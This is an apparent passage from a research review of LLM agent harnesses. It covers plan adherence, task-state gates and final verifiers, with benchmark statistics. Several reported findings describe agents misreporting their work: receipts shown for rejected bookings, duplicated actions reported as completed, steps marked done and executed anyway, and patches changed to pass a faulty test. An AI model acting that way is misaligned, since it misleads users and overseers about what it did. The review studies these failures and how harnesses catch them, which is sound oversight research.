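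Two people independently judged whether the agent had preserved its plan in 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.35, which implies that they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. The program had a kappa of 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other.

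Oota and colleagues point out that the program disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. This suggests the program isn't unusually bad at the job, but it also means people don't share a clear idea of what keeping to a plan involves, so another reasonable rule could give quite different percentages. Nobody checked the program against human judgement on the other three benchmarks.

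Raters agree far more when the question is simpler. Liu and colleagues asked only whether an action was part of navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching it or validating the patch. Two people and a program agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). This kappa covers more than two raters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

Liu and colleagues also give partial credit. Their compliance score is

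PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, and POC is the share that first occur in the right order. PPF falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain. If an agent reproduces the bug before it reads the code but otherwise follows the plan, it scores about 0.91, the geometric mean of 1, 0.75 and 1. An all-or-nothing check like Oota and colleagues' would fail the same run.

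### Task success

The table gives DeepSeek's success rates. For each of the four columns named after a planning mode, the researchers used that mode for every task. For the last column, the model chose a mode for each task.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in prompt | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 72.1% |
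| SWE-bench | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 46.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 5.1% |

Adding a plan to the prompt made little difference. Success on ALFWorld then rose from 48% to 84% with the hierarchical executor and to 92% with search. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor raised success from 36% to 44%. The other models also improved on SWE-bench, Gemma from 13% to 29% and Qwen from 22% to 33%.

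Controlling the order of work helps only with certain executors and in certain environments. The predefined and sequential executors control it too, but on WebArena they did worse than an agent with no plan, and on SWE-bench they did about the same. On Mind2Web, no executor beat DeepSeek working without a plan. The benefit was much larger on ALFWorld than elsewhere.

### What structure adds beyond extra attempts

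Search tried an average of 3.3 plans per task with DeepSeek on ALFWorld, which gave it an obvious advantage. To test how much this explained, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and let the same judge choose among the attempts. Success rose from 44% to 53%. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 60%, so extra attempts alone can't explain the 92% success rate for search.

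On SWE-bench, three runs without a plan, followed by the judge, solved 41.0% of the bugs, compared with 40.0% for search. The hierarchical executor solved 44.2% in a single run, only about three points more than the repeated runs.

Search also needs an environment that the harness can reset between attempts. Resetting is easy with a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository, but it doesn't work once the agent has sent an email or made a payment.

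The hierarchical executor's 36-point lead on ALFWorld over a plan in the prompt is the cleaner result, because the executor makes one attempt. When Oota and colleagues ran it three times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, it reached 96%, compared with 92% for search. This comparison favours the hierarchical executor, because the count assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt, whereas search had to rely on its judge. With multiple attempts allowed, search has no clear advantage over repeating a good executor, which is simpler.

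It is less clear that the 36 points come from enforcing the plan's order. The hierarchical executor makes more calls to the model and generally uses more tokens. It also repeats the original task to every worker and tells each one to look around before acting. Any of these differences could help an agent that would otherwise lose track. Oota and colleagues argue that computation can't be the whole explanation, since search used fewer tokens than the hierarchical executor on ALFWorld and succeeded more often. But they did not run the hierarchical executor with its steps shuffled, or with workers that saw only the original task. Either test would show how much the plan's order matters.

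The completion figures also suggest that following the plan wasn't essential. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor completed about 81% of its planned steps and finished the whole plan in only 37% of tasks, but it solved 84% of all tasks. It therefore solved at least about 47% of tasks with part of its plan unfinished. The sequential executor completed all of its planned steps but solved only 63% of tasks.

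The gap between planned and completed steps was more extreme on SWE-bench. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged almost 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. It finished the entire plan in 0.5% of tasks, yet hierarchical planning was still the most successful mode.

These figures complicate the claim that routing closes the gap between plan and execution. Oota and colleagues don't apply their matching program to the routed runs, because the harness sets and records the order of steps, which preserves the structure by construction. The test is harder for runs with a plan in the prompt, since every step must match an action. Few of the hierarchical runs on SWE-bench could pass it, because the agents left most of the steps undone.

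### Letting the model choose the mode

Routing works as intended only if the model can choose a suitable mode. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded in 72% of tasks when it chose the mode itself. It would have succeeded in 84% if it had always used the hierarchical executor and in 92% if it had always used search.

To find out whether the model was responding to individual tasks at all, Oota and colleagues compared its choices with a policy that ignores the task. This policy uses each mode as often as the model did but assigns the modes at random. Its expected success rate is

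TSR_null = Σ (nₚ / N) × S(p)

The sum runs over the four modes, nₚ is the number of tasks for which the model chose mode p, N is the number of tasks, and S(p) is the success rate when every task uses mode p. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, this gives 74.5%, slightly more than the 72.1% it achieved with its actual choices. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, the differences ranged from −2.5 to +0.9 points, and none was distinguishable from chance. The models seem to prefer certain modes without matching them to the task.

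Giving DeepSeek extra time to reason before choosing a mode lowered its ALFWorld score from 72% to 66%. Showing it eight example tasks with the modes that had solved them raised the score to 79% without the extra reasoning and 81% with it.

Choosing modes better might not help much. Always picking a successful mode when there was one would have reached 95% on ALFWorld, but three attempts with search reached 98%. For these models, a builder would usually do better to find one good executor for the environment and use it throughout. Gemma was an exception on WebArena, where it scored 43% when it chose the mode itself and 38% with the best single mode.

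### Plan quality and success

If agents often depart from their plans, plan quality may matter less than expected. Oota and colleagues had a language model score each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 using only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The scoring scheme comes from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which evaluates an agent's goals, plans and actions separately.

The plans' scores were only weakly related to success. DeepSeek's plans for the prompt averaged 2.84 and led to success in 48% of tasks. Its search plans averaged lower, at 2.53, but had a 91% success rate in the runs that the judge scored. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's score and the task's outcome was never stronger than 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

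This doesn't show that good plans are useless. Most of DeepSeek's average scores are close to the maximum of 3, so they vary too little to predict much. The judge also sees the plan before anyone knows where the objects are, so it may give a high score to a plan that reads well but starts in the wrong room. The scoring scheme marks down unnecessary steps, which makes it a poor fit for a set of competing search plans.

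Changing the plan while keeping the executor the same gives more direct evidence. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) did this with 158 difficult WebArena tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts with its own step-by-step plans, and 10.7% with plans from GPT-4.1-mini. The difference is only about eight tasks, but it suggests that a better plan can help even when the executor is free to ignore it. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly gives agents subgoals written by people, so that their remaining failures reflect execution more than planning.

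Liu and colleagues removed either the reproduction or the validation phase from the standard bug-fixing plan and found that an incomplete plan could hurt performance more than having no plan. Some of the harm was indirect, because DeepSeek-R1 began to produce badly formed tool calls when the plan changed, which ended many of its runs early.

The standard plan improved results in Liu and colleagues' study, while the plans in Oota and colleagues' prompts slightly lowered DeepSeek's score on SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues used a workflow based on established software practice, and their agents could run tests. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its own plan and could not test the fix.

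### What an auditor can learn from a written plan

A written plan is weak evidence of what an agent did. On three of the four benchmarks, agents carried out each planned step in order less than half the time, at least by Oota and colleagues' strict measure. The model proposes the plan before it has seen most of the environment.

A departure from the plan isn't necessarily a fault. Liu and colleagues found some bugs that agents fixed only when not given a plan. Under the standard plan, which required reproducing the bug first, the agents wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to pass it. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". An auditor therefore has to ask why the agent departed from the plan and whether the change broke an important rule.

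Even when an agent's actions match its plan, the plan may not have caused them. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two records to read first. In the retail tasks, gpt-5.6-luna read record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, 85% when there was no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first.

The model could follow the plan, but in the runs where the plan put A first, it would usually have started with A without the plan. Its default depended on the order of a list. In a separate set of retail tasks, the model read the record at the top of the list first in 97% of runs without a plan. When Li and colleagues reversed the list, it never read the same record first.

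These newer models followed a simple priority much more reliably than Oota and colleagues' agents followed whole plans. But the tasks are very different, because Li and colleagues measured only which record the agent read first. Following the priority also did little to improve the final result. Across 1,080 complete runs with three models, supplying a plan changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan.

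The routed harness records which step it handed out and when, which is more useful to an auditor than a plan. But the worker may ignore the step, so this record doesn't prove that the worker carried it out. The worker's one-sentence report doesn't prove it either, because it is the model's own statement, and the final answer only summarizes these reports. To establish what happened, an auditor needs the log of actions and their results, stored separately from the plan. Testing whether the plan made any difference requires running the task again with a different plan.

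## Task state that is shown to the agent, turned into instructions or enforced

Oota and colleagues' hierarchical executor kept its own record of the plan but used it only to hand out steps in order. A harness can also show the agent which steps are done, turn the record into an instruction for the current request, or block actions that contradict it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared these options on the same tasks and models in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B completed 38% of ten-step projects without an error when it had only the conversation, and 98% when a gate enforced the task state.

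### The task-state machine

Zhang and colleagues represent the state of a task as

G = (V, E, σ, α)

V is the set of steps, E the prerequisites between them, σ the status of each step, and α the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly told the agent to repeat. The harness works out each status by a fixed rule:

- A step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it.
- It is done if the harness holds a receipt for it.
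- It is blocked if any of its prerequisites isn't done.
- Otherwise it is still to do.

Only a receipt marks a step as done, never the agent's own statement.

The agent's model builds this state machine by reading the user's project brief, and revises it when the user changes the plan midway. Workflow engines, which store the state of a business process so that it survives a crash, enforce similar rules, but a developer must write the steps in advance. Building the graph from conversation introduces errors. Qwen3-235B extracted more than 99% of the original prerequisites correctly, but handled the changes that followed a cancellation correctly in 81–91% of episodes.

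In the main experiment, every step has a completion code and every request carries a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing both. The code identifies the step and the number shows that the execution is new, so a program can score the result exactly. This line is weaker evidence than confirmation from an outside system, because the agent copies both parts from text it has already seen. A second version of the experiment provides better evidence by having the agent call tools that write the work-order number into a file.

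The agent can make six kinds of error:

- It repeats a finished step without authorisation.
- It carries out a cancelled step.
- It carries out a blocked step.
- It fails to carry out a requested step that is ready.
- It carries out a step that the user didn't request.
- It refuses to repeat a step when the user has authorised the repeat.

A gate with access to the task state can stop the agent from repeating finished steps or running cancelled and blocked ones. It can't force the agent to act, so the agent may still omit steps or refuse to repeat them. The gate also needs information about which step the user meant in order to stop unrequested steps.

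### Four ways to use the same state

Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the same brief in four conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** The agent has only the brief and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** The harness adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
- **Instruction:** A separate model call, the *matcher*, identifies the step that the user means. The harness then adds one line telling the agent what to do, for example that the step is blocked and it should not perform it. The agent can ignore this line.
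- **Enforcement gate:** The harness adds the same instruction and also rejects any attempt to carry out a blocked or cancelled step, or to repeat a finished one without authorisation.

The checklist has an advantage over the instruction and the gate because it comes directly from the program that generated the task, so it is always right. The other two rely on the state machine that the model built, including any mistakes in it.

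*FlowAgent* (2025) had already combined advice before a decision with a check afterwards that rejects invalid actions. Its workflows came from existing datasets, whereas here the state comes from the user's brief.

Each episode lasts 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and removes a prerequisite from another. The script also includes two requests for blocked steps, two new mentions of finished steps, a question about the cancelled step and one properly authorised repeat. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes none of the six errors.

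### When the user mentions a finished step again

In one ten-step procurement project, the agent obtains an insurance certificate under work order #W1941. Five turns later, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new number, #W7375. Under the brief, the agent should confirm that the step is done and book nothing unless the user explicitly orders a redo.

Given the raw transcript, Qwen3-235B booked the work again under the new number. It did the same with the checklist, even though its reply noted that the list already marked the step as done. When the harness added the instruction, that was enough to prevent a second booking in this case. The agent answered that it had completed the step under #W1941 and that no further action was needed. In the enforcement condition, it quoted the old receipt instead of booking again, so the gate had nothing to reject.

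Zhang and colleagues studied why agents repeat finished steps by replaying more than 200 such turns for each model and changing one thing at a time. The table shows how often the agent repeated the step.

| Change to the turn | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21% | 47% |
| Accurate checklist added | 10% | 48% |
| Instruction not to repeat the step added | 1% | 34% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% | 49% |
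| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-235B usually treated the message as a new order. In 42 of the 52 repeats the researchers examined, it checked the prerequisites in its reply and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already done. It seems to have relied more on its own earlier receipt than on the checklist.

The smaller Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of 103 repeats, it wrote that the step was done and then wrote the booking line anyway. When it had to call a tool instead of writing a line, it repeated only 2% of finished steps. The text format therefore caused many of its errors in the main experiment.

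### Success rates

The table gives strict success on ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per figure. Its last column uses a more lenient scoring rule.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B without reasoning, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% | 79% |
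| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% | 90% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

Each episode has 16 scored turns, and a single error fails it. With the raw transcript and no reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly and succeeded in 38% of episodes. Independent errors would give a success rate of only 22% (0.91¹⁶), so errors tend to occur in the same episodes.

The main and lenient scoring rules differ when an agent writes that a step is cancelled and that it will take no action, but still quotes the completion code and the new work-order number. The main rule counts this as carrying out the step, while the lenient rule treats it as a quotation. In the lenient column, the checklist accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining differences between the checklist and the instruction, and between the instruction and the gate, could be due to chance on these ten-step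 projects.

The version with real tools avoids this ambiguity because the agent either calls a tool or doesn't. Over 50 ten-step episodes, Qwen3-235B succeeded 34% of the time with the raw transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The instruction's advantage over the checklist therefore looks real. Enforcement added no measurable benefit over the instruction, and the gate never rejected a call.

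Qwen3.6-35B scored 52%, 58%, 88% and 88% in the same four conditions. When the user asked for a blocked step, this model sometimes carried out the prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed each call because the state permitted it at that moment, although the user had requested only the last. A stricter gate that also rejected any step the user had not requested raised success to 96%, but with 50 episodes that increase could be due to chance.

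The differences were smaller when Qwen3-235B could reason before each reply. On the ten-step projects, adjacent conditions in the table were then indistinguishable, but the total rise from 80% to 95% is probably real because the confidence intervals for those two figures don't overlap.

Much of the improvement from reasoning also depended on one sentence in the brief, stating that the agent performs each step once. In an earlier version of the tasks without that sentence, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 29% on the raw transcript. Adding the sentence raised the success of DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, the strongest model in the study, from 16 of 32 episodes to all 32.

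A clear rule and a capable model were enough to keep track of a 15-step project, which supports the view that better models can take over work from the harness. However, the sample is small, and even 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true success rate of about 89%.

### A ledger that the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also told Qwen3-235B to keep its own status ledger, which the harness showed back to it on every turn but never checked. Without reasoning, the agent succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects with its own ledger, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, it succeeded in 79% with the ledger and 59% with the checklist.

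They suggest that writing down the state influences the agent more strongly than reading it. The replayed turns fit this explanation, because rewriting the agent's own receipt as prose made repeats more common. A test of two memory systems also fits. Adding the most similar past exchanges to the transcript word for word raised success on ten-step projects to 67%. Adding summaries from Mem0, a memory program that extracts facts from a conversation, gave 43%, about the same as the transcript alone.

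But under the lenient scoring rule, the ledger's lead almost disappears (81% against 79% on ten-step projects, and 80% against 77% on longer ones). Much of its apparent advantage may come from discouraging agents from quoting new work-order numbers in their refusals. The ledger is also a poor safeguard against repeating steps. Of the 26 repeats that the researchers traced in ten-step projects, 24 happened when the agent's own ledger already marked the step as done.

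### What limits each method

Checklists and instructions help only to the extent that the agent follows them. On 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the instructions not to act, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. Each episode contained five or six such instructions, and Qwen3-235B disobeyed at least one in 17% of episodes.

Enforcement still depends partly on the agent's obedience, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as needing none. The gate can stop a wrong booking without the agent's cooperation, but the agent must also make the right bookings to succeed. In this experiment the gate always came with the instruction. When the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation, the gate rejected wrong actions but the agent left required steps undone. Success with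 the gate fell from 98% to 66% for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects and from 97% to 26% for Qwen3.6-35B on 15-step projects.

The gate also depends on correct state. To test this, the researchers randomly changed "done" marks and deleted prerequisites during 15-step projects:

| Average corruptions per episode | Success with the gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

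A false "done" mark was the most harmful change. All 12 episodes with only this corruption failed, while none of the 16 with only a deleted prerequisite did. In most cases the agent followed a wrong instruction and skipped the step, so the gate rejected nothing, and an audit of its refusals alone would miss the problem.

The researchers calculated that rebuilding the harness's "done" marks from the stored receipts before each decision would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the corruption had changed. The calculation doesn't replay the rest of the conversation, but it shows the value of keeping the evidence separate from the status derived from it.

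Even without deliberate corruption, a mistake in building the graph can block correct work. Such mistakes caused 35 of the 68 omitted steps across 1,280 Qwen3-235B episodes with the gate. A simple program flagged every affected episode by checking for missing completion codes, circular prerequisites and cancelled steps that other steps still required. The harness could run this check and, when it finds a fault, replace the gate with instructions, which the agent can override.

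The matcher is harder to protect. The main experiment used a limited set of phrasings, and the matcher almost always found the right step. When another model reworded the requests, its accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%, but success on 15-step projects fell sharply in the two conditions that rely on it:

| Condition | Usual wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 41% | 50% |
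| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% |

Nearly all the mismatches came from one type of rewording. For instance, "the major equipment acquisition" meant placing the main equipment order, but the matcher linked it to a neighbouring step. The harness then reported to the agent that the work was done or blocked, and the agent complied. An agent with only the transcript interpreted the same request correctly.

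After the rewording, an instruction did no better than an accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the gate show the user which step it has identified, and prompt the user for the step when it can't identify one. That prompt would not catch this error, because the matcher identified the wrong step with high confidence.

Token use is less of an obstacle. On ten-step projects, the instruction and the gate used no more tokens than the raw transcript, even counting the matcher's tokens, because the agent's replies were shorter. The checklist used 34% more because every copy of it stayed in the conversation.

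### Refusals that look like finished work

At first, the harness reported a rejected booking to the agent only at the start of the next turn. By then the user had already seen the agent's reply, which included what looked like a valid receipt. For Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 rejected bookings would have looked like completed work to someone following the conversation, even though the harness had the correct status.

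The researchers fixed this by sending the rejection back to the agent within the same turn, so it could rewrite its reply before the user saw it. None of the next 89 refusals for this model read as completed work, and the success rate did not change. The timing of the rejection was therefore enough to cause or prevent the false report.

Agents can also misreport actions that do take effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. When explicitly told to act exactly once, frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes and weaker models in 18%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its final message is a poor way to detect the error.

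Some harnesses store the agent's claims about its progress separately from the verified state. *StateGate* (2026) lets the agent write down its view of its progress, but the gate checks a different, authoritative record before the next stage can begin.

### When enforcement pays

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when failures are frequent and the stored state is enough to identify them. It makes no difference when such failures are rare and hurts when the gate's decision is wrong. They tested the same methods on two existing benchmarks: the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy, and PM-Bench, a test of remembering to act at the right time.

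| Benchmark and model | No added state | State shown | Instruction or warning | Enforcement gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Qwen3-235B | 39% | 52% | 49% | 54% |
| Airline, Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | not tested | not tested | 76% |
| PM-Bench, Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| PM-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. The agent's model turned the policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked each proposed change against the customer's records. This raised Qwen3-235B's success rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 26. The smaller model's success rate rose by three points, which could be due to chance.

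The difference fits the condition well. Without the gate, 24% of Qwen3-235B's episodes contained a change that broke one of the rules, and all of these episodes failed, so rescuing every one would have added 24 points. Only 3.5% of Qwen3.6-35B's episodes contained such a change, so even a perfect gate could have helped little. That model's mistakes were mostly wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, in requests that the policy allowed.

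But the condition only compares enforcement with doing nothing. Qwen3-235B succeeded almost as often when it was shown the relevant state and rules as when they were enforced. The difference in forbidden changes was clearer. The agent made 26 in 100 episodes without help, four when it could see the state, eight when it received a warning it could override, and none with the gate. A company that must never issue a forbidden refund has good reason to use the gate, even if the agent completes nearly as many tasks when it is only shown the state.

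Faulty rules are a serious practical concern because they can block correct changes. The researchers revised two rules after comparing them with the benchmark's reference solutions, and the revised set blocked none of the 49 correct changes in those solutions. When the model generated rules again from the same policy, using the format from before the revision, the new set blocked 10 of the 49. Most of the difference came from variation between attempts at generating the rules. A company without reference solutions might not notice faulty rules until the gate started refusing legitimate requests.

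Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, provide a more independent test with four hand-written gates on the same airline benchmark. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for the small model gpt-4o-mini, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. They break the gain down by whether a gate ever refused an action on a task:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 percentage points

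The gates blocked actions on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. Success on the other 24 rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance. Adding gates brought no improvement on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden actions.

Reddy and colleagues also found a gain for the stronger GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. One gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but another was right in only 2 of 42.

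A gate can't supply an action that the agent forgets. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a ledger that the harness fills only from successful database reads. With both, Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail tasks but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on telecom tasks. Across three models, almost all the remaining telecom failures were missed actions. The study doesn't separate the effects of the ledger and the gate, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Some harnesses for terminal work address omissions by preventing a run from ending until set exit conditions are met.

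*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents when the stored state isn't enough to determine whether an action is right. It simulates a week in 80 steps. The agent goes about everyday activities and must notice when an earlier task becomes due, for example when an appointment slot opens. It can see the clock, email and other channels only if it checks them. As in Battleship, the score is an F1, which here combines the share of the agent's selections that were due with the share of due tasks that it selected.

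Zhang and colleagues used a matcher to judge from the text which tasks were due, and a gate to reject all others. Qwen3.6-35B's matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate rejected an average of 21.5 selections per run, of which 16.8 were correct. This lowered the score below that of the raw transcript. A gate that rejected only finished or cancelled tasks scored 0.66, slightly above the raw transcript but still below the checklist.

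The problem here seems to be the weak matcher, since other systems use judgements about free text successfully. The system in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of pending intentions and has the model assess separately whether the current evidence justifies acting. It can also suppress an action whose conditions don't hold. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the PM-Bench score from 0.52 to 0.76. This suggests that the accuracy of the judgement matters more than whether it concerns free text, although the result doesn't isolate the effect of blocking actions.

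Before deploying a gate, a builder can check part of the condition by running the gate's rules over logs of past work and counting the failures they would have caught. Zhang and colleagues did this with a third Qwen model on the airline tasks. The rules would have applied in only 3% of episodes, so the researchers skipped the trial with the gate. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it left the prediction untested for that model.

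Enforcement is also likely to help less in real work than it did in the procurement tests, where one program generated all the projects, a single cooperative user followed a script, and the tools never failed. The same program also generated software-release projects, on which the instruction and the gate again helped but the checklist didn't. The researchers ran just 32 episodes per condition with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the one model they could reach only through its developer's service. PM-Bench covers one simulated week, so repeated runs can't show how the methods would perform in a different week.

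The study also leaves out budgets, deadlines and conflicting obligations, for which the harness would need more than four statuses to decide whether a step may run. The agent cannot appeal when the gate refuses a step, so a wrong entry in the record can block legitimate work until someone corrects it.

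## A supplied plan and a final check in customer-service tasks

In the task-state experiments, the harness intervened at each request. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, by Yukun Zhang, Kemu Xu and Yishen Chen (September 2026), instead tests a plan given to the agent at the start of a task and a verifier that accepts or rejects the result at the end. The plan raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points. The verifier acted too late to raise the success rate, but it cut false passes from 57% of runs to 21%.

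### The retail tasks and the hidden scorer

Most of the experiments use retail tasks introduced in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) and carried over into *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The simulated customers want to cancel, change, return or exchange something, and the agent works with a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The store's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

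The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must identify all the items to exchange before it acts. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. GPT-4o exchanged one first and then could not exchange the other.

After the conversation, a scoring program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain facts, such as a price. The agent never sees the correct state or the list of required facts. The program leaves much of the procedure unchecked, so an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation can still pass.

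The scorer also makes mistakes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a retail answer key that exchanged an item for itself, which the policy forbids. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the successor to the benchmark, corrects such errors. The simulated customers are unreliable too. Barres and colleagues reviewed 50 retail conversations and found six in which the customer's mistake made success impossible. These faults affect runs with and without a plan, so they mostly add noise to the comparison between the two. They matter more when assessing the verifier, because some of its apparent errors may be scoring errors.

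### A plan compared with shuffled words

Adding a plan makes the prompt longer, and extra text alone might change how a model behaves. Zhang, Xu and Chen therefore compared each plan with a control text made of shuffled words from the store's policy, with the same word count and wrapper as the plan. The control contains no usable instructions, so any difference should come from the plan's content.

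People wrote a separate plan for each task, and all models received the same plan for a given task. One 95-word plan lists the tools to call, in sequence. The agent should identify the customer, load the account and the order, and find a larger water bottle and a brighter desk lamp. It should then present both exchanges, wait for confirmation, and exchange only what the customer finally confirms.

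The experiment covered five models and 24 tasks, with up to three repetitions. For the main result, the researchers kept the 23 tasks that require a change to the database and dropped MiniMax-text, which never succeeded without a plan. They matched runs with the same model, task and repetition number and averaged the differences:

effect = (1/n) Σ (Y_plan − Y_control)

Y is 1 if the scorer accepts the result and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of matched cells, here 265. The plan raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36. In 25 cells, a conversation ended before the harness could insert the text. In the other 240, agents succeeded 110 times with the plan and 92 with the control.

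The shuffled words don't seem to have hurt the models. Agents scored 1.9 points higher with them than with no added text (interval −3.5 to 7.1).

The gain is less certain than it appears, because a 90% interval is a lenient standard. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 14 points, and leaving out either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-turbo makes even the 90% interval include zero.

| Model | Success with no plan | Plan minus control, in points | p-value | Corrected p-value |
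|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.3% | +13.4 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| Doubao-pro | 52.2% | +4.3 | 0.599 | 1.000 |
| Kimi-32k | 11.6% | −1.4 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-turbo | 10.2% | +13.3 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| MiniMax-text | 0.0% | 0.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Testing five models makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the lowest p-value by five, the next by four, and so on. After this correction, no single model's result is significant at the 5% level.

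The plan helped more on complex tasks. The researchers split the tasks by the number of actions in the reference solution, at the median of four, and found a gain of 13.0 points in the more complex group and 2.1 in the simpler one. Splitting by the number of different tools or by a measure of dependency produced the same two groups, so the evidence for this pattern comes from a single exploratory split of 23 tasks.

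### What the authors of the plans knew

Nobody recorded what information people had when they wrote the plans. Under the lamp plan, the agent should prefer an AC adapter to a battery, and a battery to USB power. In a similar task that Yao and colleagues describe, the preference for an AC adapter is in the customer's instructions, which the agent can't see. If the people who wrote the plan took the preference from such instructions, they gave the agent part of the answer as well as a sequence of steps.

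The harness checked the plans for forbidden field names and some long passages from the hidden task data, but this check wouldn't catch a paraphrase. Leaked details could also explain the larger gain on complex tasks, where the agent has more details to get right. A second control with the same steps but no facts about the customer would separate the effect of the steps from the effect of leaked details.

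Plans that the models wrote themselves before the task helped less consistently. They raised Qwen-turbo's success by 17 points compared with the shuffled words, but the other three models' results changed by between −7 and +3 points. This fits Oota and colleagues' finding that including a model's own plan in the prompt made little difference.

Barres and colleagues had already tested an extreme case on telecom tasks by giving agents the exact sequence of tool calls. This increased success, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. But these agents did worse when their policy also spelled out a workflow for each type of problem, perhaps because the two sets of instructions were confusing together.

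Even a good plan can go out of date during a conversation. *Prefix Executability* (2026) suggests this is one reason added validation helped less consistently in the newer τ³-bench than in tests where the whole task is known in advance. On τ³-bench, GPT-5.4 had its highest success rate, 51%, with an advance plan, while Llama-4 scored 18% with or without one.

### What the verifier rejected

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Xu and Chen ran six models on 16 retail tasks with seven harness configurations. One configuration added only the final verifier. After the conversation, the harness sends up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, to the model that acted as the agent. If the reply contains the word "INCOMPLETE", the harness rejects the result. The verifier can't read the database or send the work back for repair.

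| Scorer's judgement | Rejected | Not rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 83 (61%) | 54 | 137 |
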